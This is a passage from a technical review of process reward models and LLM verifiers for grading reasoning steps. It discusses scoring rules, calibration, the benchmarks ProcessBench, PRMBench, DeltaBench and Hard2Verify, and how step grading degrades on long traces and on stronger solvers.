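If a PRM has learned to predict success, as PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels do, there is a good argument for using only its last score, which is based on the whole solution. Multiplying the scores penalises a solution that started with a low chance of success, even if the solver then succeeded.

In an example with invented scores, a verifier rates two four-step solutions. Solution A takes a difficult but sound route and scores 0.40, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. Solution B looks promising at first and then goes wrong, scoring 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60. The product of the scores is 0.15 for A and 0.18 for B, so the flawed solution ranks higher by product, while A ranks higher by last-step score.

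The detailed results from Zhang and colleagues only partly support their preference for last-step scoring with such PRMs. Of the four PRMs they list as trained on *Math-Shepherd* data or by a similar method, only one did better with last-step scoring than with the product when the solver had 7 billion parameters, and the gain was 1.1 points. With the 72-billion-parameter solver, the product did at least slightly better for all four. Part of the shortfall comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where two of the PRMs did 5.5 points worse with last-step scoring when the smaller solver was used. The argument for last-step scoring is sound if the scores are good estimates of success, and for these PRMs they may not have been. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing by the last score means no longer checking the process.

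### Which kinds of error are hardest to detect

*ProcessBench* labels the location of an error but not its type. Song and colleagues built *PRMBench* to compare error types. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified flaw. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps, an average of 13.4 per solution. Its score combines an F1 for wrong steps with an F1 for correct ones, and random guessing scores 50.

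| Flaw added by GPT-4o | People | Average of 14 open PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 68.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| False statement | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 81.3 | 56.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
| False statement made with confidence | 86.1 | 64.2 | 78.6 | 71.8 |
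| Missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 | 65.7 |
| No flaw (a different correct solution) | 96.2 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

PRMs scored lowest on redundant steps, but many of the redundant steps they fail to flag shouldn't count as misses. A redundant step can be true and follow from the steps before it. The labelling rules described earlier generally count such a step as correct, and the Qwen team counted PRM800K's neutral steps as correct, so a PRM trained on those labels isn't trained to flag it.

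The results for missing conditions are more worrying. The best PRM scored about 61 and the best critic 63.3, while people scored 81.6. To catch this flaw, a verifier has to detect an omission, such as a missing check that x isn't zero before dividing by x. Monte Carlo labels rarely penalise such a gap.

Several verifiers also accepted most steps, whether right or wrong. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of the wrong ones. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, a PRM trained in the *Math-Shepherd* style, accepted 95.0% and flagged 13.0%. GPT-4o, prompted as a critic, was more balanced, accepting 82.9% and flagging 58.2%. It still missed over 40% of the wrong steps, even though it had written these kinds of error into the benchmark itself.

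An error's position affected how often PRMs detected it but made little difference for the strongest critics. Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B more often detected errors that came later in the solution. For Math-Shepherd-7B, this is probably again because the completer has more room to repair early mistakes.

The errors GPT-4o introduced by rewriting steps may not resemble the ones that solvers make. A solver's mistake usually fits the reasoning around it, and the solver builds on it. A rewritten step may clash with the steps around it or differ in style, which could make it easier to spot. That might be why confident false statements were the easiest type for PRMs to detect. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the rewrites valid, so up to 8% may be faulty.

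Some PRMs may also have been trained on the original solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore leaves PRMs trained on PRM800K out of its *PRMBench* comparison. One such PRM, Llemma-PRM800k-7B, scored only 52.0, so training on the solutions doesn't guarantee a good score. All these scores are from early 2025 or before, and the ranking of error types will probably stay accurate longer than the scores.

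### Whether a score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match the frequencies they are supposed to predict. Of all the steps that score about 0.9, nine in ten should then be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the scores into bins and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share correct in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of scores in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means that the scores are off by ten percentage points on average.

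Poor calibration makes it hard to choose a threshold. For the two Skywork PRMs, Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K. At that threshold, Skywork-PRM-7B passed 82.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 31.9% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, evidently because the same score meant different things on easy and hard problems.

#### Predicting success

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with six solvers, comparing its scores with the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Depending on the solver, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH problems and from 0.24 to 0.51 on 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The scores were nearly always too high. For the solver with the largest error, overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error.

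This matters to a developer who uses the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. If a solver succeeds with probability p, it needs about log(0.01) / log(1 − p) attempts for a 99% chance of at least one right answer. That is 2 attempts if p is 0.9 and 44 if p is 0.1. When Park and colleagues used the raw scores to set the number of attempts, Llama-3.1-8B usually got one attempt per MATH problem and answered 46.7% of the problems correctly. With recalibrated scores, it used 36% of the maximum 64 attempts and answered 62.2% correctly, close to the 64.4% it achieved with all 64.

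These results don't show that the PRM misjudges steps, because the Qwen team trained it to grade steps, not to predict success. The PRM also has no information about which solver will continue. If a strong solver succeeds from some point 80% of the time and a weak one 10%, no single score can match both rates. Park and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the scores to each solver's own success rates. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) later applied a different correction to the same PRM and also reduced the error in most cases, except where the PRM was already well calibrated.

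#### Predicting whether a step is correct

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran a more direct test in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, using the human labels in *ProcessBench*. They compared three verifiers, including one built by their employer, FuturixAI. That verifier is a 27-billion-parameter-class language model with an extra layer that returns a probability for each possible verdict in a single pass. The other two were Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and an ordinary judge built on the same language model as FuturixAI's verifier.

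Before correction, the FuturixAI verifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073 on individual steps, and the ordinary judge had an ECE of 0.211. After the team fitted a correction on 100 labelled solutions, all three verifiers had an ECE between 0.011 and 0.015. So a small set of human labels can make step scores closely match how often steps are correct on average, at least for solutions similar to the labelled ones.

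However, calibration is a poor guide to how many errors a verifier finds. With 100 labels, the three almost equally calibrated verifiers had first-error F1 scores of 77.2 (FuturixAI), 72.2 (Qwen) and 68.2 (the ordinary judge). An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 steps, 130 are wrong. A verifier gives 900 steps a score of 0.95, and 45 of those are wrong. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.15, and 85 of those are wrong. Both scores are exactly calibrated, yet the verifier has confidently accepted 45 of the 130 errors, or about 35%.

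The correction also may not carry over to harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor used their verifier to grade whole answers during a solver's training, they fitted the correction on problems of mixed difficulty. On problems that the solver mostly failed, the average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. In other subjects, answers with an uncorrected score above 0.9 were right 94% of the time on general knowledge questions, 76% on graduate-level science and 74% on programming tasks. These figures also concern whole answers, and nobody has shown that step scores behave better outside mathematics.

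### What a high score on ProcessBench leaves out

*ProcessBench* and *PRMBench* are still standard tests, and *GPRM* (2026) uses both. The table lists average first-error F1 on *ProcessBench* for the main verifiers discussed so far.

| Verifier | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B (2024) | PRM | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | PRM | 73.5 |
| FuturixAI's verifier (2026) | Single-pass verifier | 77.2 |
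| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | PRM | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct (2026) | Critic | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking trained with TIPS (2026) | Verifier that reasons in writing | 85.2 |
| o1-mini (2024) | Critic | 87.9 |

A model from 2024 has the highest score in the table. Reasoning models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the best current ones probably score higher.

Verifiers have little room to improve on o1-mini's score, because the experts who labelled the solutions sometimes disagreed. When three of five experts settled a label, the other two had disagreed with it. On Omni-MATH, a typical expert agreed with the final label for about 83% of flawed solutions and 94% of sound ones, which corresponds to an F1 of 88. The average F1 over all four parts of the benchmark is about 91. This estimate favours the experts, because their own votes helped set the labels and the team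 had removed the disputed cases. A verifier that scores in the low nineties is therefore close to the limit of what the benchmark can measure.

Such a score could still hide a serious weakness. A verifier could pass every sound solution and locate every error in solutions with wrong answers, yet miss every error behind a right answer, which an answer key can't catch either. On Omni-MATH, this verifier would locate 500 of the 759 errors, for an F1 of 79.4. On GSM8K, where only seven right answers rest on wrong steps, its F1 would be 98.3. Its average over the four parts would be 88.8, higher than o1-mini's. Researchers who report *ProcessBench* results should separately give accuracy on the 521 solutions that reach right answers through wrong steps, as the Qwen team did.

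*ProcessBench* also leaves out the solutions its experts couldn't agree on, about three in ten, and these probably include many of the subtle errors and borderline gaps on which a verifier would be most useful. o1-mini scored 68.8 on a sample of 394 *PRMBench* cases, which suggests that it was further from solving the task than its *ProcessBench* score implies. Part of the difference, though, comes from *PRMBench* counting flaws, such as redundancy, that *ProcessBench* doesn't.

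The solutions in *ProcessBench* average between five and nine steps, and the models that wrote them usually worked straight through to an answer. A verifier can reread the whole of such a short solution for every step it checks. It seldom has to work out whether the solver abandoned an approach or corrected a mistake thirty paragraphs later.

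## Does step grading get worse as traces get longer?

Verdicts on whole traces get worse with length even when a verifier grades each step as accurately as before, because one false alarm is enough to reject a sound trace. It is harder to tell whether verifiers also grade individual steps less accurately in longer traces. Critic models did on the main benchmark of long traces, but its longer traces probably also came from harder problems, which could explain the decline.

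Longer traces have more steps to grade and more text to keep track of. Their reasoning also differs, with more detours, repetition and corrections of earlier mistakes. Most studies vary all of these at once, so they can't show which one makes grading worse.

### More steps, more false alarms

If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and its errors are independent, a trace of T correct steps passes with probability 0.98^T. The table gives this probability for three trace lengths, along with the results for lower false-alarm rates and for clustered false alarms.

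| False alarms | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of correct steps, independent | 82% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.5% of correct steps, independent | 95% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% of correct steps, independent | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% of correct steps, in runs of ten | 98% | 82% | 67% |

The verifier needs a false-alarm rate 20 times lower to pass 200-step traces as often as it passes 10-step ones. False alarms also make real errors harder to locate. If the verifier catches a wrong step 80% of the time, it correctly identifies the first error in 74% of traces when that error is at step 5, but in only 11% when it is at step 100, because it has usually flagged a correct step earlier.

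Multiplying step scores penalizes long traces. If each step scores 0.98, a sound 100-step trace has a product of 0.13. A 10-step solution with nine steps at 0.98 and one clearly wrong step at 0.20 has a product of 0.17, so the flawed solution ranks higher. Using the lowest step score instead doesn't fix this if the scores are noisy. If 2% of correct steps score below 0.5 by chance, 87% of sound 100-step traces have at least one step below 0.5.

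Real false alarms are often correlated, so verifiers reject fewer sound traces than these numbers imply. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose fact checker wrongly rejected a statement about sums of consecutive integers after retrieving evidence about a related but different claim. The system then flagged 18 steps in a row. Knock-on flags of this kind made up 44% of its false alarms. In the last row of the table, the verifier flags correct steps in runs of ten, and two thirds of sound 200-step traces pass instead of 2%.

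False alarms can also concentrate in particular traces. Suppose a verifier never flags a correct step on easy problems but flags 4% of correct steps on hard ones, and the two kinds of problem are equally common. The average false alarm rate is still 2%, and about half of all sound 200-step traces pass, but almost none of the sound traces for hard problems do.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how far actual verifiers depart from the simple formula. In the experiment, four open-weight models read 1,920 traces by Nemotron 3 Super on 2026 AIME problems. The traces averaged 13,025 tokens and about 154 steps. Each model listed the defects it found, with step numbers, and the four models then settled on a joint list.

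The jury found errors in 372 of the 384 traces that reached a wrong answer and in 505 of the 1,536 that reached the right one, so it passed 67% of the right-answer traces. Even if all 505 were sound, that pass rate would correspond to an independent false-alarm rate of only about 0.3% per step. At a rate of 2%, only about 4% of the right-answer traces would have passed. A current verifier can therefore grade long traces without rejecting nearly all of them.

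No human checked the jury's flags, however, and the experiment doesn't show how many errors the jury missed. The high detection rate on wrong answers doesn't settle this, because the jurors may have solved some problems themselves and searched for a fault wherever the trace's answer differed from their own.

### Outcome scores and step scores in 14 subjects

If step grades accumulate errors, a verifier that gives one grade to the whole solution might work better on long traces. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* and tested it on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They trained a PRM and an outcome reward model that return scores in a single pass, and a version of each that writes out its checks before scoring. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the training solutions, and a larger Llama model labelled the steps.

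The mathematical argument is easiest to follow for multiplied scores. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the errors in the step scores add up:

log P̂ − log P = e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T,

where P̂ is the verifier's product, P is the true one, and e_t is the error in the logarithm of score t. If these errors average zero, are independent and have variance v, the expected squared error of the sum is T × v. Suppose a typical step score is off by 5%. After 10 steps the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and after 200 steps by a factor of about 2.

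Lee and colleagues prove that a PRM's expected squared log-error grows at least in proportion to T if each step contributes some error on average and nearby errors aren't too strongly correlated. For outcome models, they prove a limit that doesn't depend on T. But that proof assumes a bound on the variance of the outcome model's error, an assumption that could fail if long traces are harder to judge.

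As the number of steps increased, both PRMs became worse than the outcome models at predicting whether the answer was right. The team also compared the average solution length in each subject with how much a verifier improved on a majority vote. The correlation was −0.608 for the PRM that writes out its checks and −0.058 for the ordinary PRM. For the outcome models, it was 0.399 with written checks and 0.316 without. With only 14 subjects, a correlation must be larger than about 0.53 in either direction to be distinguished from chance, and only the −0.608 is.

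That result fits the false-alarm arithmetic. The PRM with written checks rejects a solution at the first step it considers wrong, so each additional step is another chance to reject a sound solution. The arithmetic explains the ordinary PRM's results less well. Lee and colleagues got similar results whether they used the product, minimum, average or last of its step scores. Averaging and last-step scoring don't compound errors as steps are added, so the ordinary PRM's weakness probably has other causes, such as noisy training labels.

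Length also affected the training data. To train the PRM with written checks, the team kept a check only if it matched the existing labels on every step up to the first error. If a judge matches each label 95% of the time, independently, a 5-step check passes 77% of the time and a 30-step check only 21%. The filter therefore removed many long examples. It left 94,156 written checks for this PRM, compared with 171,780 for the corresponding outcome model, whose checks each had to match only one label.

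Gains were smallest in subjects where the remaining training examples differed most in length from the test solutions. But when the team improved the labels and relaxed the filter, more examples remained and the verifier did no better. Their lengths still didn't match the test set well, so this doesn't clearly test whether losing long examples caused the problem.

The 14-subject results cover few long traces. The team sorted solutions into eight groups by length, and the longest group ranged from 14 to 162 steps. The results show that step grading can have trouble even on traces much shorter than a modern reasoning model's.

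#### Solutions with a wrong step and a right answer

Lee and colleagues also tested their verifiers on what they call "aha" solutions, in which a solver makes a mistake but still reaches the right answer. They took these from *ProcessBench*, where the 521 cases discussed earlier make up 15.3% of the solutions. PRMs did particularly badly on them. Larger outcome models did better than smaller ones, while larger PRMs did worse.

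The test scored verifiers on whether they predicted that the answer was right, so a PRM that correctly rejected the solution for its wrong step was marked as failing. The larger PRMs may have lost points because they were better at detecting errors. The label "aha" is also too generous, since the *ProcessBench* annotations don't record whether the solver noticed its mistake.

The outcome models used the reasoning rather than just recognising a familiar final answer. Their performance fell sharply when the team replaced the steps before the last one with steps from other solutions, and it fell more for the larger models.

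### Longer traces in DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, the main human-labelled test on long traces. It contains 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models (QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Of these, 562 are for mathematics problems, 373 for programming, 154 for physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 for general reasoning.

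The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. Hundreds of short steps would have been hard for people to label, so the team had GPT-4 group them into sections, each covering one subtask. A trace has 16 sections on average and 53 at most. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees marked whether each section contained an error, helped towards the answer, changed strategy or reflected on earlier work.

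The verifiers had to find every wrong section, not just the first. For each trace, He and colleagues calculated recall, the share of wrong sections that the verifier flagged, and precision, the share of its flags that were right. They combined the two into an F1 score and averaged it over all traces. This differs from first-error F1, so the DeltaBench and *ProcessBench* scores aren't directly comparable.

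| Verifier | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 | Lowest-scored section is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | Critic | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 | n/a |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4 | n/a |
| o1-mini | Critic | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9 | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4 | 41.1% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | PRM | 11.7% | 15.6% | 12.0 | 12.6% |
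| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 31.6% |

The best critic found more than half of the wrong sections, but over 60% of its flags were false alarms. The best PRM found fewer than a third of the wrong sections. o1-mini was the strongest verifier on the short solutions in the earlier *ProcessBench* comparison, but it ranked near the bottom of the critics on this test.

Verifiers were usually best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. A reader can often check a calculation from one line, but a bad strategy may become visible only after several sections. Models were also worse at judging their own traces than those of other models. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose score was 36% lower on its own traces. A model that makes a mistake because it misinterprets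 the problem is likely to misinterpret it again when checking.

#### Critics declined with length

Critics did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and much worse at 4,000 to 7,000. PRM scores stayed fairly level but were lower overall. He et al. suggest that PRMs are more stable because they grade sections in sequence, while critics process the entire trace at once. This can't be the full explanation, because a PRM's score for a section also depends on all the text before it. PRMs that find few errors at any length also have less room to get worse.

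Verdicts on whole traces can become less reliable as traces get longer, even if a PRM's score per section stays steady. Suppose a PRM flags half of the wrong sections and 5% of the correct ones. In a 10-section trace with two errors, it catches one error and raises 0.4 false alarms on average. In a 40-section trace with eight errors, it catches four and raises 1.6. Its recall is 50% and its precision about 71% in both cases. But the chance that an error-free trace passes without a false alarm falls from 60% at 10 sections to 13% at 40.

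DeltaBench is a poor test of how many sound traces a verifier will reject, because its team used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors. Its scores show how well verifiers find errors in flawed traces, so a developer who wants to measure false rejections needs a separate test.

The PRM results also depend heavily on the threshold. He and colleagues marked a section as wrong if its score was below μ − σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the PRM's scores on the dataset. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 16% of sections, however many contained errors. The threshold also comes from the same traces it is used to test.

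The last column of the table compares scores only within each trace, so it doesn't need a threshold. By this measure, Skywork-PRM-7B did much better than RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, although Skywork's F1 was ten points lower. The threshold made Skywork look almost useless, even though it gave its lowest score to a wrong section in nearly a third of traces.

#### Results for newer models

The verifiers tested in the original DeltaBench paper are now old, but newer ones score less of an improvement than one might expect. Under DeltaBench's scoring rules, Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 43.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, less than three points above the best critic in the original test. Three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 47.9 when they debated their findings.

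The team also reports balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps caught and the share of correct steps passed. On DeltaBench, Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 and the jury scored 61.5. On competition mathematics solutions that averaged only about nine steps, they scored 73.7 and 82.3. The lower DeltaBench scores are consistent with long traces being harder to grade, but the two tests also differ in subject, solver and annotators. He and colleagues acknowledge that DeltaBench's human labels may contain subjective biases, and noisy labels would lower even a very good verifier's score.

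*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, to locate errors in traces with wrong answers. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed 48 of these locations and confirmed 42 as real errors. This suggests that Astra raised few false alarms, although the two models may make the same mistakes. The audit didn't look for errors that Astra had missed. It also can't show whether Astra would accept a long, correct trace, because all the traces were already known to be flawed.

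Long traces also make it harder to tell where an error began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a mistake can look plausible when the solver makes it and become suspicious only when its consequences appear. A verifier that reads step by step may therefore correctly detect that a trace is flawed but flag the step where the problem surfaces instead of the step that caused it. For example, if a solver wrongly assumes at step 12 that a function is increasing and gets an impossible value at step 90, the verifier may accept step 12 and reject step 90.

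Verifiers have similar difficulty outside mathematics. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested them on records of AI agents doing research. GPT-5.4 located the first error in 21.5% of easier records but only 5.0% of harder ones. The team sorted the records by complexity and by how subtle the errors were, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Is it the length or the problem?

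Solvers tend to write more on hard problems, which verifiers also have more trouble with. A verifier could therefore do worse on long traces even if length itself made no difference. Lee and colleagues found that the majority vote in their 14-subject study also became much less accurate on longer solutions, even though majority voting doesn't use the steps.

Longer traces fail more often for some solvers than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted solutions to MATH problems into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its third and fourth shortest groups, but only 44.4% in its longest. Accuracy barely changed with length for QwQ and Qwen3, whose long traces mostly contained extra checking and reformulation. Long R1 traces will therefore include many failed attempts, while long QwQ traces may be mostly sound but repetitive. DeltaBench includes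 traces from both model families.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) shows that simply comparing long traces with short ones can be misleading. For one Qwen3 model, longer traces were less often correct, with a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy. The correlation nearly disappeared when the researchers compared traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully the solver wrote it out. The study measured solvers, but the same method would work for verifiers. Researchers could take one flawed solution, add harmless checks and restatements, and see whether a verifier still finds the error. None of the verifier studies above did this.

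*ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison because it keeps the problem and the solver the same. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a long, disorderly trace and then a short, tidy solution. The team used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score both parts of the output from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model on 1,000 problems. The scores separated the two solvers fairly clearly on the tidy solutions but overlapped heavily on the long traces. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces' branching and revision, which are rare in the tidy solutions used to train such PRMs.

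A clear separation between two solvers doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, since nobody labelled the steps. In a second experiment, which gave a more practical measure, the team used PRMs to select 1,000 of 59,000 traces and trained a smaller model on them.

| How the team chose the training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
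| Math-Shepherd PRM, scoring the long traces | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 72B PRM, scoring the long traces | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 72B PRM, scoring the tidy solutions | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |

The Math-Shepherd PRM did worse than random selection on every test, but the Qwen PRM did much better than random, even when it scored the long traces. Scoring the tidy solutions instead helped only a little, adding one correct problem out of 30 on AIME 2024. The experiment therefore supports the view that PRMs are less suited to long traces, but it doesn't show that they fail completely.

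### How to grade an error that the solver withdraws

The labelling rules described earlier give different labels to errors that the solver withdraws, such as x = 2 in the algebra example. The choice of rule matters most for long traces, because most of their errors may have no effect on the answer.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), a different group from the multi-domain team, traced which steps depend on which. They had Gemini models divide 1,260 solutions into small steps and link each step to the earlier ones it used. The solutions covered competition mathematics, science questions and debate topics. For the mathematics and science problems, another Gemini model judged whether each reasoning step was correct, given only the earlier steps linked to it.

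In traces by reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the solver had tried an approach and abandoned it. Another 6.0% contributed to a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A verifier that rejects a trace at its first error will therefore reject many traces for errors the solver no longer relies on.

The 79.6% is probably somewhat too high, because a wrong step counts as unconnected if the automatic labelling misses a link between it and the answer. The labelling had an F1 of 0.87 for links when checked against the team's own manual corrections. If a pipeline found 87% of links, it would find every link in a five-link chain only about half the time. Many steps have more than one route to the answer, which reduces the problem, but some of the errors labelled "unused" were probably used.

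Solvers also often withdrew steps that were already right. Where a solver explicitly contradicted or corrected an earlier statement, the judge rated 64% of the original statements and 84% of the replacements as correct. So a verifier can't treat each "wait" as a sign of an error. It has to check the withdrawn step and the replacement separately.

The timing of a solver's repairs may be more informative than their number. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. Early, isolated repairs were often compatible with correct reasoning, while failed traces more often had repeated backtracking towards the end. A rule that penalised every repair equally would ignore this difference in timing.

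Some false statements aren't mistakes. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a solver may suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Or it may try x > 0 and x < 0 in turn, although they can't both be true. Lee and colleagues found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 patterns of working through alternatives. A verifier should check whether the later steps follow from the assumption and whether the solver has covered all the cases, not whether the assumption is true.

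For long traces, it makes sense to record both whether each step was wrong when the solver wrote it and whether the final answer still depends on it. In the algebra example, x = 2 was wrong, but the answer of 15 doesn't depend on it. In the face-mask problem, the claim that there are two days in a day was wrong, and the answer does depend on it, even though the answer is right. A developer choosing between finished traces should mainly penalise errors that the final answer depends on. Someone studying how often a solver makes mistakes should count all errors.

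A PRM that reads from left to right can judge a step only from the text up to that point. *GPRM* argues for grading each step with the whole trace in view, because some steps turn out to be useful only later. But the verifier then has to keep track of all the text in a long trace, which DeltaBench's critics struggled to do.

Benchmarks also need to distinguish errors that the solver later fixes from errors that survive. DeltaBench's annotators marked whether each section contained any error, and verifiers had to find every section that did. A verifier that ignored an error because the solver later fixed it could therefore lose points for a reasonable decision. This may explain some of the low recall on DeltaBench, and scoring fixed and surviving errors separately would show how much.

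### Where one step ends and the next begins

A per-step false-alarm rate means little without the size of the steps, because the chance that a sound trace passes depends on how many steps it is divided into. The traces in the AIME experiment had one step for about every 85 tokens, while DeltaBench has one section for about every 276. At DeltaBench's rate, a 13,025-token trace would have about 47 sections instead of 154 steps. With a 2% false-alarm rate per unit, the same sound trace would then pass 39% of the time instead of 4%.

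Larger units don't necessarily make a verifier more accurate, because each one contains more that can go wrong. A single section might contain the error x = 2, the check that exposes it, and the correction to x = 3. If the annotator can give the section only one label, marking it wrong gives no credit for the correction, and marking it right leaves the error unrecorded.

Units can also be too small. Wang and colleagues note that the usual split at blank lines can cut through a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. A verifier may then have to grade half an equation. They tried splitting only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence, but they say this method needs further study.

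Even a single sentence can contain both a claim, which can be right or wrong, and a plan. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee and colleagues give the example of a solver that says x should be 17 but that it ought to check. They split such sentences in two and didn't grade the plans for correctness. This makes the record more precise but produces many units, an average of 456 per trace for QwQ on AIME problems.

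A language model can divide a trace by meaning instead of by punctuation, as GPT-4 did for DeltaBench. Wang and colleagues warn that such a model may place the boundaries differently each time and may even alter the text. The boundaries seem to affect verification. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models could locate the first error in their own reasoning fairly precisely when they had written it as a series of separate thoughts. The researchers checked those locations against the verdicts of three models, not human labels. When the three disagreed, the researchers used the earliest error that any of them had named, so a single early false alarm would be treated as the correct answer.

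## Does step grading keep up when stronger models write the solutions?

The best general models of 2025 were fairly good at grading olympiad proofs by solvers of their own generation, but the process reward models (PRMs) of the time missed most of the wrong steps. Results from 2026 are more mixed. In one test, one of the strongest solvers accepted most of the flawed university-level proofs. On research-level proofs, a recent model missed almost half of the errors mathematicians found.

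A stronger solver makes grading harder even if its solutions aren't longer. Its errors are subtler, and it works on problems that the verifier may be unable to solve. It also makes fewer errors, so a larger share of the verifier's flags are false alarms. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 42% of steps are wrong, 92% of the verifier's flags are right. If a better solver gets only 2% of steps wrong, 25% of the verifier's flags are right.

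### Olympiad proofs by GPT-5, Gemini and Claude

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests step grading on solutions written by strong models. The Salesforce team took 80 recent problems from ten olympiad-level competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step proofs, and the team kept 200 of them, containing 1,860 steps in total. In 78.5% of cases, the problem was open-ended, so a verifier couldn't just compare the final answer with one it remembered.

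The team employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. All the annotators could consult the official solutions. Grading a proof took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, and the work took more than 500 hours in total.

Under the strict grading rule, a step is wrong if it contains a mistake, claims something without enough support, or builds on an earlier wrong step. Of the 1,860 steps, 780 were wrong. The reported percentages imply that 42 of the 200 proofs were sound throughout and that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four of those.

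Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. The table shows eight of them. Balanced F1 combines the first two columns.

| Verifier | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1 | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
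| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0% | 48.4% | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a first-error F1 of 78.3 on *ProcessBench*, so its score fell by more than half. Length doesn't explain the drop, because the proofs average 9.3 steps, close to the average for the flawed olympiad solutions in *ProcessBench*, although each step may contain more reasoning. The rule about steps built on errors doesn't explain it either, because finding the first error doesn't involve the steps after it.

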